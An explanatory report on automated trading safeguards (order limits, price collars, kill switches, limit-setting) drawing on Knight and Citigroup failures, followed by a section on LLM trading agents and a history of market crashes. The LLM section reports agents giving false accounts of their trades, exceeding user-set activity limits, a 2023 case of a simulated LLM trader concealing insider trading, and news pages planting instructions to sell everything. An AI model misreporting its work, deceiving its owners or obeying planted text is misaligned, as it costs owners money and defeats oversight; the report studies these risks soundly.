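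| Comparison with the parent order | Yes | No | No |
| Second person to check changes | Yes | No | Yes |

The simplest automatic limits cap the size of an order. A firm needs one limit for the number of shares and another for their value, since 10,000 shares might cost $20,000 or $20 million. It can also compare an order with the share's average daily trading volume. Citigroup had a hard block at 95% of that average for orders sent straight to the market, but not for orders sent through its execution algorithms. The FCA concluded that applying it to those orders too would have cancelled the entire basket. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade body, FIA, recommends that systems refuse to trade any instrument for which no limit has been set.

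A price collar rejects orders priced too far from a reference price. In the earlier order book, the midpoint was $10.01, so a 5% collar would reject any bid above $10.51. A market order has no price for the collar to check. In May 2018, Citigroup lost $2.7 million when it bought 2 million shares of one company in a closing auction, using an order with no price limit, and the matching sell order never went through. Citigroup then began requiring senior approval for such orders.

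The choice of reference price matters as much as the width of the collar. If the reference is the latest trade, a faulty program can raise the price by 0.5% twenty times, for a total rise of more than 10%, without sending an order outside a 1% collar. Fixing the reference when the parent order arrives prevents this, but it also blocks sensible orders on a day of real news. Knight capped its prices to within 9.5% of the market quote at the time the parent order reached SMARS. But the cap didn't apply to orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, as the 212 orders did.

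Message-rate limits cap how many new orders, changes and cancellations a program can send each second. A limit of this type caused most of the suspensions inside Citigroup's execution system. Such a limit might not have stopped Knight, whose router made an average of about seven trades a second for each customer order, which isn't extreme for a fast program. FIA warns that a rate limit should never reject a cancellation, because a program sending too many orders also needs to cancel a lot of them.

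Position limits cap what a trader or desk can hold, and capital limits cap the money the whole firm has at risk. Both have to count open orders, meaning those not yet filled. If a desk with an $80 million limit holds $70 million and has $8 million of open orders, another $5 million order could take it to $83 million, so the check should reject it. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these left out open orders.

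It also matters whether the limit applies to gross or net positions. Knight's long and short positions totalled $6.65 billion, but they nearly cancelled out, leaving a net position of only $350 million. Net limits suit a business whose positions really hedge one another, but a program that buys and sells the wrong shares at random will also look hedged.

A duplicate-order check looks for orders with the same share, side, size and price within a short time. But an execution algorithm may legitimately send orders for 300 shares a minute all day, so the check works much better if it adds up the child orders and compares the total with the parent order. FIA also describes a cap on repetition. After a strategy has traded and re-entered the market a set number of times, the system disables it until an authorised person turns it back on.

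### Hard or soft, and where

CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's summary, reports that hard blocks are mandatory in the EU and soft blocks are strongly recommended. Hard blocks suit orders that the desk should never send, and soft blocks suit orders that are unusual but sometimes right. The London desk had a soft block at $100 million for baskets but no hard block, so a trader working alone could approve a basket of any size. The new $4 billion hard block is about 69 times the order that the trader meant to send, so even with it in place, a mistaken $580 million basket would have triggered only the soft block.

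A firm needs checks at different points in an order's path, including at the gateway to the exchange, after the last program that can create or change an order. Knight checked customer orders before they reached SMARS, and the orders passed because nothing was wrong with them. The fault was in SMARS itself, which came after the last check.

Checks only at the gateway would have missed Citigroup's mistake for a while, because the algorithm had split the basket into child orders of ordinary size. A firm can check a basket's value most easily before the algorithm splits it. At the gateway, the firm can check the running total of the child orders. The broker and the exchange can then apply their own limits in case the firm's have failed.

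A check is much less useful if it depends on the program it checks. Power Peg's own counter was supposed to stop it, but Knight accidentally disabled the counter while reorganising the code. Citigroup made a similar mistake in January 2021, when it turned off a check in its router that another system already performed. Because of a software bug, this also turned off the router's checks on duplicate orders, price and volume. Four months later, a client's order set off about 600 child orders a second.

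The bank's monitoring staff didn't notice, because their alerts came from the check that was off. The exchange spotted the problem at 14:27, but the orders weren't stopped until 14:45. By then the router had generated 1,066,493 of them. At 600 a second, well over half came after 14:27.

An independent check should also get its data from a source other than the trading program. Exchanges offer "drop copies", near real-time reports of a firm's trades that don't pass through that program. A risk system that adds up drop copies will have the right position even if the trading program's count is wrong. The risk system also has to keep up when trading is heavy, which Knight's position monitor failed to do on 1 August. EU firms have to show that their systems can process twice the highest volume of the previous six months, according to ESMA (2026).

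A check can also fail because it has no data. Citigroup's soft block on baskets couldn't find a price and let the trader continue. If a check can't calculate an order's value, it should treat the order as too large. This will occasionally stop good orders when a data feed fails, but a firm probably shouldn't sell $58 million of something without knowing its price.

ESMA reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in 2024 because of the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which took place during Citigroup's accident. ESMA found that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but that they set up and governed them in different ways, not always robustly.

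### Setting a limit

A limit that is too low interrupts normal trading, and one that is too high allows large losses. Here is an invented example. A desk's gross exposure peaks at about $40 million on a typical day. On two days out of three the peak falls between $31 million and $51 million, and the logarithm of the peak follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25. If *L* is the limit in millions of dollars, the expected number of false stops in a year of 250 trading days is

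250 × [1 − Φ(ln(*L*/40) ÷ 0.25)]

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable stays below a value. With a limit of $80 million, ln 2 ÷ 0.25 is 2.77, the chance of a false stop on any day is about 0.28%, and the desk can expect 0.7 false stops a year.

Now suppose that a fault adds $2.5 million of unwanted exposure a second, as at Knight. The worst time for it is the start of the day, when the desk holds nothing and the whole limit is available to the faulty program. The loss is roughly

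*c* × (*L* + *r* × *d*)

where *c* is the share of the position's value lost in getting out of it, *r* is the rate at which exposure grows, and *d* is the delay before the block takes effect. For *c*, the table uses Knight's 7%, which is probably too high for smaller positions.

| Limit | False stops a year | Loss with no delay | Loss with a 60-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 47 | $3.5 million | $14.0 million |
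| $60 million | 13 | $4.2 million | $14.7 million |
| $80 million | 0.7 | $5.6 million | $16.1 million |
| $100 million | 0.03 | $7.0 million | $17.5 million |
| $120 million | under 0.01 | $8.4 million | $18.9 million |

If a false stop costs $50,000 in missed trades and a serious fault happens once in ten years, the average yearly cost with no delay is about $1.1 million for the $60 million limit, $0.6 million for the $80 million limit and $0.7 million for the $100 million limit. The frequency of faults is a guess, but it doesn't matter much here. If faults happen only once in 50 years, the $80 million and $100 million limits cost almost the same.

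Delay in checking a limit matters more than the limit's exact size. Halving the limit from $120 million to $60 million saves $4.2 million per fault but causes 13 false stops a year, while removing a 60-second delay saves $10.5 million and causes none. A desk whose limit depends on a screen that refreshes every minute should therefore reduce that delay before adjusting the limit. The delay disappears only if the check counts each order before it is sent.

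The calculation is least reliable for the rarest days, and one year of data can't confirm an estimate of 0.03 false stops a year. Some busy days are predictable, such as those when a major share index changes its members. Suppose the desk's typical peak is $80 million instead of $40 million on four such days a year. An $80 million limit would then cause about two more false stops a year. Risk staff could double the limit for those four days, as long as the higher limit expires automatically at the close. Citigroup's 15% threshold, which was meant for the markets of March 2020, had no expiry date.

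A single limit won't suit every program either. The FCA's 2025 review found that most of the firms it covered varied their limits by type of algorithm and asset. CMS notes that EU firms must use data to document how they chose their limits, and should collect statistics on how often each one triggers. A limit that has never triggered may be set correctly or so high that it does nothing, and the firm can find out by sending a test order just above the threshold.

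Traders shouldn't be able to change their limits without approval. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed the maximum size in their quoting system about 985 times without the required approval, and 31 of the changes were increases. The traders didn't know they needed approval, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. Software can enforce the rule by blocking each change until someone outside the trading desk confirms it.

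### Releasing new software and going back

New versions of a program are risky, so firms tend to release them in stages. The FCA saw firms send small pilot trades to the live market and study the results before expanding. Knight released its code in stages too, but the exchange's retail programme didn't start until 1 August. Presumably, no flagged orders reached the servers before then, so the staged release didn't test how the servers would handle them. It would have been safer to send a few flagged orders through each server on the first morning, with a very low position limit, before accepting the rest.

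Software could have checked that all eight servers ran the same version, without a second technician. Each server can report a short code calculated from its installed files, and the router can be set not to start if the codes differ.

Rolling back to the previous version is safe only if it restores a combination of code and orders that used to work. Before July 2012, SMARS held the Power Peg code but received no orders with the flag. Knight's team restored the old code while flagged orders were still coming in, a combination it had never tested. To roll back safely, the team would first have had to block those orders. Few people would work that out during an emergency, so firms should write down and rehearse a rollback before the release.

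Changes to the safeguards need testing as well. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm when they change its thresholds, alert triggers or kill-switch logic.

### The kill switch

A kill switch cancels a program's open orders and prevents new ones. FIA calls it a last resort and suggests that it may be redundant where traders, brokers and exchanges all have adequate pre-trade controls. But a firm may not know that its controls are inadequate. Knight had assessed its own controls and concluded that they met the SEC's rule. It lost an average of about $10 million for each minute the router stayed connected, so a switch pressed after ten minutes would have prevented most of the loss.

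The kill switch should run separately from the program it has to stop. Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel the basket through the same system that had created it. Many exchanges let a firm view and cancel its orders through a separate connection. If the firm's whole network fails, that connection may be down too. The remaining protection is then cancel-on-disconnect, in which the exchange tries to cancel a firm's waiting orders when it loses contact with the firm. This service is usually optional, because losing all orders at once can leave a trader without a hedge.

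A kill switch doesn't close positions, and Knight still had $6.65 billion of them when it stopped. Stopping can even add risk. If a program has bought $10 million of one share and is about to sell $10 million of another short as a hedge, the switch leaves the purchase unhedged. Some switches therefore still accept orders that reduce risk, but this works only if the record of positions is right. The market maker in the earlier example, whose trade reports were missing, could have kept selling under such a switch because its records still showed that it held shares.

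Firms can give each program its own kill switch, so that stopping one doesn't stop the others. People will also press a switch sooner if it doesn't shut down the whole desk. A broker needs a switch for each customer too, and FIA says the customer shouldn't be able to undo the broker's decision.

Some firms use software that automatically shuts down trading when losses or positions pass a set level. At Knight, one trading group had such a shutdown for certain strategies, but the router did not. The SEC found that the technology staff also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

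### Small losses that add up

None of these limits would stop a program that loses small amounts on many reasonable orders. Suppose a program trades the shares of 300 companies at about $10 each. It buys 200 shares of each company and then sells them, repeating this 500 times a day, and a fault makes it lose the two-cent spread on each share every time. The program loses $2,000 a day per company, or $600,000 in total. It sends about 13 orders a second, never holds more than $600,000 of shares, and trades at the market price. If the desk has the $80 million limit from the earlier example, the program uses less than 1% of it.

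The loss is hard to find in the desk's daily results. If the profit from its other strategies has a standard deviation of $1 million a day, the average shortfall takes about 11 trading days to reach two standard errors, and by then the fault has cost nearly $7 million. A cap on daily losses would help only if it were so tight that ordinary bad days also triggered it. A cap on losses over a month would eventually be triggered.

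Checking the cost of each trade is much quicker. The program makes 150,000 round trips a day, so an unexpected loss of two cents a share should be obvious within the first hour. But someone has to write down beforehand what a trade should cost, and the desk has to measure each program separately, because one program's profits can hide another's losses.

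## What changes when a language model makes the trading decision?

Pre-trade controls apply to an LLM trading agent's orders as they do to any others. But the agent's orders are much harder to predict, because the owner usually describes a strategy in plain English and the model interprets it afresh each time. Several retail brokers now let customers connect such agents to their accounts, and there is some evidence of how the agents behave.

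### From text to an order

Suppose a customer puts $10,000 in an account and writes, "Buy good companies after bad news, and never put more than 10% in one of them." Every hour, an ordinary program assembles a text for the model with the customer's instructions, the account's cash and holdings, recent prices and headlines, and a list of tools it can use. One tool might look up a company's financial statements and another might place an order. The model can retrieve more data before it trades. To trade, it writes a request in a fixed format, such as one to buy 99 shares at no more than $10.02 each. The program checks the request, sends the order to the broker, and adds the broker's reply to the text for the next step.

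The model retains nothing from one hour to the next, so the program also saves notes and includes some of them in the texts it later gives the model. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides the whole cycle into perception, memory, reasoning and execution.

Some systems split the reasoning among several roles. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes TradingAgents, a 2024 design in which LLMs play both traders with different attitudes to risk and analysts who study company accounts, public mood and price patterns. TradingAgents beat simpler methods in a simulation. Using several roles may help catch a careless mistake, but if the same model plays all of them, they probably share most of their errors. By the formula for crowds of forecasters, five analysts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent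 ones.

### Speed, repeatability, explanations and false text

A conventional program can react to a new price in well under a thousandth of a second, while an LLM usually takes seconds or longer to write out a decision. The best evidence on deployed agents comes from *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from DX Research Group, a laboratory that builds agents for crypto markets. The agents in the laboratory's first system made a decision about every five minutes, and those in its second ran on schedules of 15 minutes to four hours. Prices can move a long way between decisions, so any protective order has to be in place before the agent's next turn.

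Each decision also costs money. When the laboratory ran 416 recorded market situations through different models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $203.61 and Qwen3.7-plus, a Chinese model, cost $8.25. At those rates, making one decision an hour, day and night, would cost about $4,300 a year with the first model and $170 with the second. A $10,000 account using the first model would need to return about 43% a year to cover the cost of the model alone.

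A conventional program normally gives the same answer to the same input, but an LLM picks its words partly at random. In a variant of the same test, Barton and colleagues gave models each situation three times and didn't let them choose to do nothing. Claude Fable 5 changed the asset or the direction of its trade in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen models did so in 90–95%. The changes made no measurable difference to the results, because the models' choices were no better than chance. But they make testing harder, since an agent that passes a test once may fail it the next time. An investigator also can't reliably reproduce a bad trade by rerunning the agent, so the firm has to save the exact text that the model received and what it wrote back.

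Unlike most statistical models, an LLM can give a reason for every trade in fluent English, but the reason may be wrong or have little to do with why the agent made the trade. One agent in the laboratory's second system opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing the strategy three weeks later. Other agents reported income from a type of payment that their simulated market never made. In the first system, fabrications like these affected 13.3% of trades at the start and 6.1% three weeks later.

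These falsehoods are less dramatic than the one in a well-known 2023 experiment, now mostly of historical interest, in which an LLM acting as a simulated trader used inside information and then concealed it. They are still a problem for anyone who relies on an agent's account of what it did. The laboratory's rule is to calculate profits from the trades and ignore the figures that agents report.

A fake headline can also cause an error in a conventional program that scores headlines, but the error changes one number in a known formula. An LLM receives both its owner's instructions and the day's news as text, so a news article can introduce instructions as well as false facts. A web page might contain an instruction for any AI agent that reads it to sell everything, and some models would follow it.

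Planted good news might get an agent to buy a stock even without a hidden instruction. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, found that agents bought the stocks with the most positive news but earned just as much without headlines. This suggests that an owner worried about fake news could turn off the news feed and lose little.

### Two groups of deployed agents

The laboratory's first system ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. Customers put real money into 3,505 "vaults", each with its own agent, using the cryptocurrency ether. All the agents used the same Qwen model to trade 12 memecoins, which are crypto tokens with no business behind them. The agents made about 7.5 million decisions, about 4% of which led to an action.

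The median vault ended with about half of what its owner had deposited, and 16.2% of vaults made a profit. Fees caused part of the losses. Each swap cost 2.3%, so an agent that traded its whole balance 30 times would lose half of it even if prices never moved. Customers together withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, so some vaults, perhaps the largest, must have done much better than the median.

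The agents also tended to trade together. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same token within an hour.

The second system started in June 2026, and the published results run to mid-August. It had between 500 and 599 agents, with about 100 active at a time. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price without ever expiring, on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. Traders put up a deposit, called margin, and can take a position several times as large. If losses use up nearly all the margin, the exchange closes the position, which is called liquidation. Most accounts were "paper" accounts that started with $10,000 of pretend money and traded at live prices, but six of the 19 users also had real money in the system.

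### Settings, words and leverage

In both systems, users could write a strategy in words and set five sliders, including one for risk tolerance and one for how often to trade. Barton and colleagues conclude that the components around the model determined behaviour more than anything in the strategy text did. In the second system, each step up on the five-level risk slider raised leverage by about 0.43 on average, and no market condition they measured had a comparable effect.

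Their clearest evidence comes from a list the agents saw of the day's top three gainers, top three losers and three most traded assets, out of about 100. The agents made 46.5% of their trades in those nine assets, compared with about 9% if they had picked at random. Strong price moves might have attracted the agents even without the list, so the researchers compared the third-biggest gainer, which was on it, with the fourth, which wasn't. The agents picked the third 1.75 times as often, although the two were in similar market states. So a developer who chose to show three gainers instead of five was influencing the trades, probably without meaning to.

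Written instructions can override settings, though. When users of the second system named a leverage figure in their strategy text, the agents followed it closely. Strategy text also routinely overrode the slider for trading frequency, and some agents traded far more often than their users had set. In the first system, the slider had more influence than the text. Agents on the lowest activity setting traded on only 3.95% of their turns even when their owners wrote insistent instructions, compared with 1.51% otherwise. If a slider is meant to be a limit, the developer has to enforce it in code.

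The agents' worst habit was ignoring volatility. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by the asset's volatility when the agent opened the position. The median leverage was 5 in every group, even though the most volatile group was 5.7 times as volatile as the least volatile. Under the standard sizing rule, a difference that large should make the position about 32 times smaller for the same forecast.

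At a leverage of 5, a 20% move in the wrong direction wipes out the margin. The table shows how many daily standard deviations such a move would be, with daily volatilities calculated from the hourly ones on the assumption that each hour's move is independent.

| Volatility group | Daily volatility | Median leverage | 20% move, in daily standard deviations | Liquidation rate | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
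| Calmest | 1.5% | 5 | 13.3 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| Second | 2.4% | 5 | 8.3 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| Third | 3.4% | 5 | 5.8 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| Fourth | 4.6% | 5 | 4.3 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| Fifth | 6.0% | 5 | 3.4 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| Most volatile | 8.6% | 5 | 2.3 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

The median return got worse with each step up in volatility. The liquidation rate rose at first and then levelled off, perhaps because it depended more on how users had set up their agents than on volatility. Agents that followed recent price trends at the highest frequency setting held about 11% of the positions but had 128 of the 205 liquidations, which means roughly 18% of their positions were liquidated. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings had 411 positions and no liquidations.

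The laboratory also required agents to calculate and state how far the price could move before liquidation, before each trade, but this didn't make them more careful. They did so in only 45% of cases, and chose the same position sizes when they did. The exchange liquidated 5.8% of positions when the agent had stated the distance, against 1.2% when it hadn't. The calculation probably didn't cause the extra liquidations. The researchers think agents mostly stated the distance when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

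A mechanical rule worked better. It attached two orders to every new position, one to close it at a 2% loss and the other at a 4% gain. In a paired comparison, this improved the average result by 0.39% of the position, mostly by preventing the largest losses, though it didn't make the agents profitable. The benefit may be smaller in a real market, because the simulated trades always went through at the current price, which real stop orders don't always do. The rule also depends on working software, and in one 48-hour period a fault left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders.

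### Worse than ordinary traders

Barton and colleagues compared the second group of agents with 1,961 human-sized accounts on Hyperliquid, holding $1,000 to $100,000 each. In the four days to 15 August, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for the retail accounts. Over the week, 15% of the agents and 53% of the retail accounts were in profit.

The gap in win rates is weak evidence by itself, because trades made in the same few days tend to succeed or fail together. The researchers found that treating positions as independent made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. With that correction, the nine-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors. The agents also bet on rising prices more often than the retail traders, so a bad week for crypto would have hurt them more. The gap in the share of profitable accounts is stronger evidence. The agents also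 lost about $217,000 in total between 8 June and 26 July, and would have lost $148,000 even without fees.

These results come from one laboratory studying its own product, and outsiders can't check the raw data because it contains information about users. The laboratory doesn't seem to be hiding bad news, since it reports that its agents lose money and has retracted three of its earlier findings. A bigger problem is that the results may not apply elsewhere. Nearly all the agents used Qwen models, and they traded only crypto, where prices swing more than most shares do. A customer who buys shares without borrowing can't be liquidated. Real crypto accounts, however, would probably have suffered earlier and larger liquidations than the paper accounts, which paid no funding costs (regular payments between the two sides of a perpetual contract) and liquidated positions about twice as late as the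 real exchange would.

The replay of 416 situations suggests that a better model would not have helped, at least over short periods. Three leading models from mid-2026 fell short of the best achievable result by almost exactly the same amount. But every model in the replay received the same fixed information, so it can't show what a stronger model might find by doing its own research.

### Why a contest winner may just be lucky

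In Alpha Arena, a contest launched by the company nof1 in 2025, six models each traded $10,000 of real money on Hyperliquid. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another contest, which began in November 2025 and gave each agent $10,000 of simulated money to trade US shares and funds every hour. The paper found that models that explain finance well often struggle to trade profitably. A big advantage of live contests over backtests is that models can't have been trained on prices that haven't happened yet.

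A few weeks of trading, however, is too short a period to distinguish skill from luck. An annualized Sharpe ratio measured over a three-week contest has a standard error of about 4.2. If six models with no skill compete, the highest of their Sharpe ratios will be about 5.3 on average, far above the 1 that most hedge funds would be very happy with.

Even two copies of the same model can finish far apart. Wang ran models repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, and two runs of the same model ended 5.2 points apart on average. If the results follow a bell curve, each run has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and the best and worst of six copies would typically finish about 12 points apart. If one model really were 2 points better than another, a researcher would need about 43 runs of each before the expected gap reached two standard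 errors, but a live contest can run each day only once.

The timing of decisions matters too. In the DX laboratory's tests, two identical agents ran on schedules that differed by 15 minutes, and one lost $88 while the other gained $21.

Backtests allow many runs, but an LLM may remember the test period from its training data. Researchers can use only the months after that data ends, but this again makes the test short. Wang's benchmark covers a rally, a bear market and a crash in US shares. The agents trade through each period both with and without company names, see each headline only after the minute it was published, and are checked for information from the future.

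None of the 91 runs, which used six models from four companies, had a statistically significant alpha, the return left after accounting for the portfolio's exposure to the market and to common investment styles. That exposure explained a median of 78% of the return. The agents' choices did no better than random stocks from the same sectors. The results were noisy enough that they could hide a small amount of skill, but a large and consistent advantage should have shown up.

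The agents were better at following rules. When Wang added one rule about holding cash to the prompt, the share that a GPT-based agent kept in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points, with a drop in all six pairs of runs. This rule probably worked where the requirement to state the liquidation distance failed because it told the agent what to hold, while the requirement only asked for a calculation and left the decision open.

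Newer models do well on other tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, November 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including quantitative trading. But the overall ranking combines trading with subjects such as biology and chip design, and a model can be very good at a trading firm's set tasks without being able to beat the market.

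Published research may also understate what the best agents can do, because people with strong trading results tend to keep them private, as *Agentic Large Language Models* notes. But many of the published successes are doubtful. Only 47 of the 80 systems that Xia and colleagues examined most closely reported explicit transaction costs, and a strategy that trades every hour can easily look profitable if nobody subtracts those costs.

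### Agents in retail accounts

The largest retail deployment with published usage numbers is at Robinhood, a US broker with about 29 million customers. In May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to use outside data and services (Robinhood, 2026). Customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, according to The Information. Robinhood (2026) reported that over 150,000 customers had such accounts by the end of September, about 0.5% of its customer base.

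Robinhood also reported that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per customer per day, and most are surely not trades. Using a tool can just mean looking up a price, but Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes the daily total as agents "transacting" 30 million times.

In September, Robinhood announced agents inside its own app, for customers who don't know how to connect an outside one. A customer names the agent, picks a model and gives it instructions. A planned feature called Loops will let the agent repeat a strategy around the clock. eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect outside agents, according to Roberts.

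Robinhood's main safeguard is to restrict the agent to a separate account. This roughly limits the possible loss to the money the customer has put there, at least while the agent buys shares without borrowing. The service started with shares only, but Robinhood planned to add options and futures, which can carry a lot of leverage. Customers get a notification of each trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. Agents in the app need the customer's approval for every trade unless the customer turns this setting off, which anyone who wants an agent to trade overnight will presumably do.

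When Robinhood launched its service for outside agents, it warned that it did not control, supervise or audit them, and that customers took on all the risk of their orders. Its support team can look into a suspicious trade afterwards. It is still unclear who would be legally liable for an agent's mistakes. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, FINRA warned in its 2026 supervisory report that agents could act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, or leak private data.

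Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, says the company is giving ordinary traders tools that only hedge funds and banks used to have. He may be right, but there's little evidence so far that the tools help people pick better investments. They seem better suited to tasks with clear rules, such as keeping a fixed share of the account in cash or rebalancing every quarter. Some of the data on offer could lead to worse choices. One paid add-on tracks social media chatter about thousands of stocks, which people can fake.

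### Professional traders are in less of a hurry

Large firms have so far been more cautious about letting an LLM place trades. In November, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in believing this, but relationships do matter in markets such as corporate bonds, where people often negotiate large trades privately and a dealer may offer a better price to someone they trust.

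Others in the industry are more enthusiastic, mostly about agents that advise people. In *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents*, Mannix (2026) presents the argument that agents can help human managers by analysing investments, risks and portfolio choices on a scale that people can't match. In *Agents are invading. Will it stick?*, Graham (2026) says agent features are already common in the software that capital-markets firms use for everyday work, but wonders whether the trend will last.

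The two views are compatible. An agent that reads 500 company reports and suggests ten trades could be useful even if four of the suggestions are bad, as long as someone has time to check them. An agent that places all ten trades itself has to be right much more often. In *Why AI agents are like staff you can’t trust*, Mannix (2026) argues that risk managers need to be more adversarial because uncertainty is built into these systems. For a trading agent, that could mean testing it with fake headlines, contradictory instructions and out-of-date prices, and running each test many times, before it gets access to real money.

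## What makes many trading systems fail together?

A firm's own limits can stop a faulty program from losing too much of that firm's money, but they do much less when many firms' programs do the same thing at once. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* points out that firms' collective behaviour can threaten the financial system even when each firm manages its own risks well. Programs can act together because they hold similar positions and sell at the same time, because falling prices trigger more selling, or because they have learned to coordinate without anyone agreeing to it. The evidence on crowded positions and forced selling comes from real crashes, while the evidence on learned coordination comes mostly from simulations.

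### Crowded positions in August 2007

From 7 to 9 August 2007, many American hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost money at the same time. Most of them had sold short about as much as they owned, so moves in the overall market should have had little effect on them, and the market rose on two of the three days.

Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT couldn't see what the funds held. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), they instead simulated a simple strategy that resembled what many funds did. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short the ones that did better. If *Rᵢ* is share *i*'s return yesterday and *Rₘ* is the average over *N* shares, the weight on share *i* is

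*wᵢ* = −(*Rᵢ* − *Rₘ*) ÷ *N*

The weights add up to zero, so the strategy bets only on some shares doing better than others. Its average return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, probably in part because more money was invested in the same trades. Funds that wanted to keep their earlier returns had to borrow more.

| August 2007 | $1 long and $1 short per $1 of the fund's own money | $4 long and $4 short |
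|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.2% | −4.6% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.8% | −11.3% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.9% | −11.4% |
| Friday 10 | +5.9% | +23.7% |

With the higher leverage, a fund lost about 25% in three days. Friday's rebound reduced that loss to about 7% if the fund held on, but not if it had sold everything on Thursday evening. Its lenders or its own risk limits may have forced a fund with that much borrowed money to sell.

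Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund sold a portfolio like this in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. The sale pushed down the shares that similar funds owned, and buying back the borrowed shares pushed up the ones those funds had bet against. The other funds then lost money and cut their positions too, which moved prices further in the same direction. The evidence is indirect, and they called this a hypothesis. But it fits well with the quick rebound on Friday, which would be hard to explain if real news about the companies had moved the prices.

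A risk manager at one of these funds could easily have missed the danger. The fund in the earlier execution example limited itself to 10% of the market's volume and needed five and a half hours to trade 100,000 shares. If ten funds followed that rule and all tried to sell the same share at once, their combined orders would equal the market's entire normal volume, but each fund's records would still show a position it could sell within a day.

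### When falling prices cause selling

Some programs have to sell because the price has fallen. Suppose a fund promises twice the daily return of a share index. With $100 million of investors' money, it holds $200 million of shares. If the index falls 5%, the shares are worth $190 million and the investors' money is down to $90 million. The fund now needs only $180 million of shares, so it sells $10 million of them into a falling market.

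The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), from the committee that looks for threats to the UK financial system, cites recent evidence from South Korea that such funds can amplify falls in share prices. It also reports that AI-related shares fell sharply after the US midterm elections in November, and that some hedge funds worsened the fall by reducing their leverage.

The best-known case of this feedback is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. At its lowest that afternoon, the Dow Jones index of large US companies was nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. It recovered most of the sudden drop within minutes.

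A joint report that September by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, focused on one large sale. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its execution algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the market's volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

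A volume target can be less cautious than it looks, because high volume doesn't always mean that there are plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and passed them quickly back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The algorithm responded to the extra volume by selling faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to complete a sale of that size.

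At 2:45:28 the futures exchange automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the contract's price soon began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling, because dealers who didn't trust the prices had stopped quoting. A few market orders traded at one cent a share. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' prices minutes earlier.

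People still disagree about the cause. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the sale made up less than 9% of the volume during that time, and that more than half of it happened while prices were rising. In 2015 US authorities charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with spoofing the same contract, which means placing orders he didn't intend to fill. The CFTC said his large orders had contributed to the crash, but his program had stopped a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017), Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin blamed a large sell order in an already strained market, not the spoofing. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, also in 2017, found that high-frequency traders didn't start the crash but made it worse.

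Most of this dispute is about what started the fall. There is much less disagreement that it went so far because buy orders had become scarce and programs kept selling anyway. A supervisor can't prevent every large or dishonest order, so the shortage of buy orders seems the more useful problem to work on.

### Pausing the whole market

US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the 1987 crash, but the 2010 Flash Crash didn't trigger them. The lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, and it didn't apply after 2:30 p.m., so the crash was both too small and too late in the day. Since 2013 the thresholds have been lower and have been based on the S&P 500.

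| Fall from the previous close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute pause | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute pause | Trading continues |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

These breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, each time after a 7% fall. They give people time to find out what has happened and put buy orders back in the book. They may also encourage investors to sell early for fear of being unable to sell later, which probably contributed to the falls in China in January 2016. China's new circuit breaker paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. It closed the market twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and regulators then suspended the breaker.

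The US introduced Limit Up-Limit Down for single shares, also in 2013. For most large companies, it bans trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the past five minutes. A share that has averaged $10.00 can trade only between $9.50 and $10.50. If the best quote stays at either limit for 15 seconds, all exchanges pause trading in the share for five minutes.

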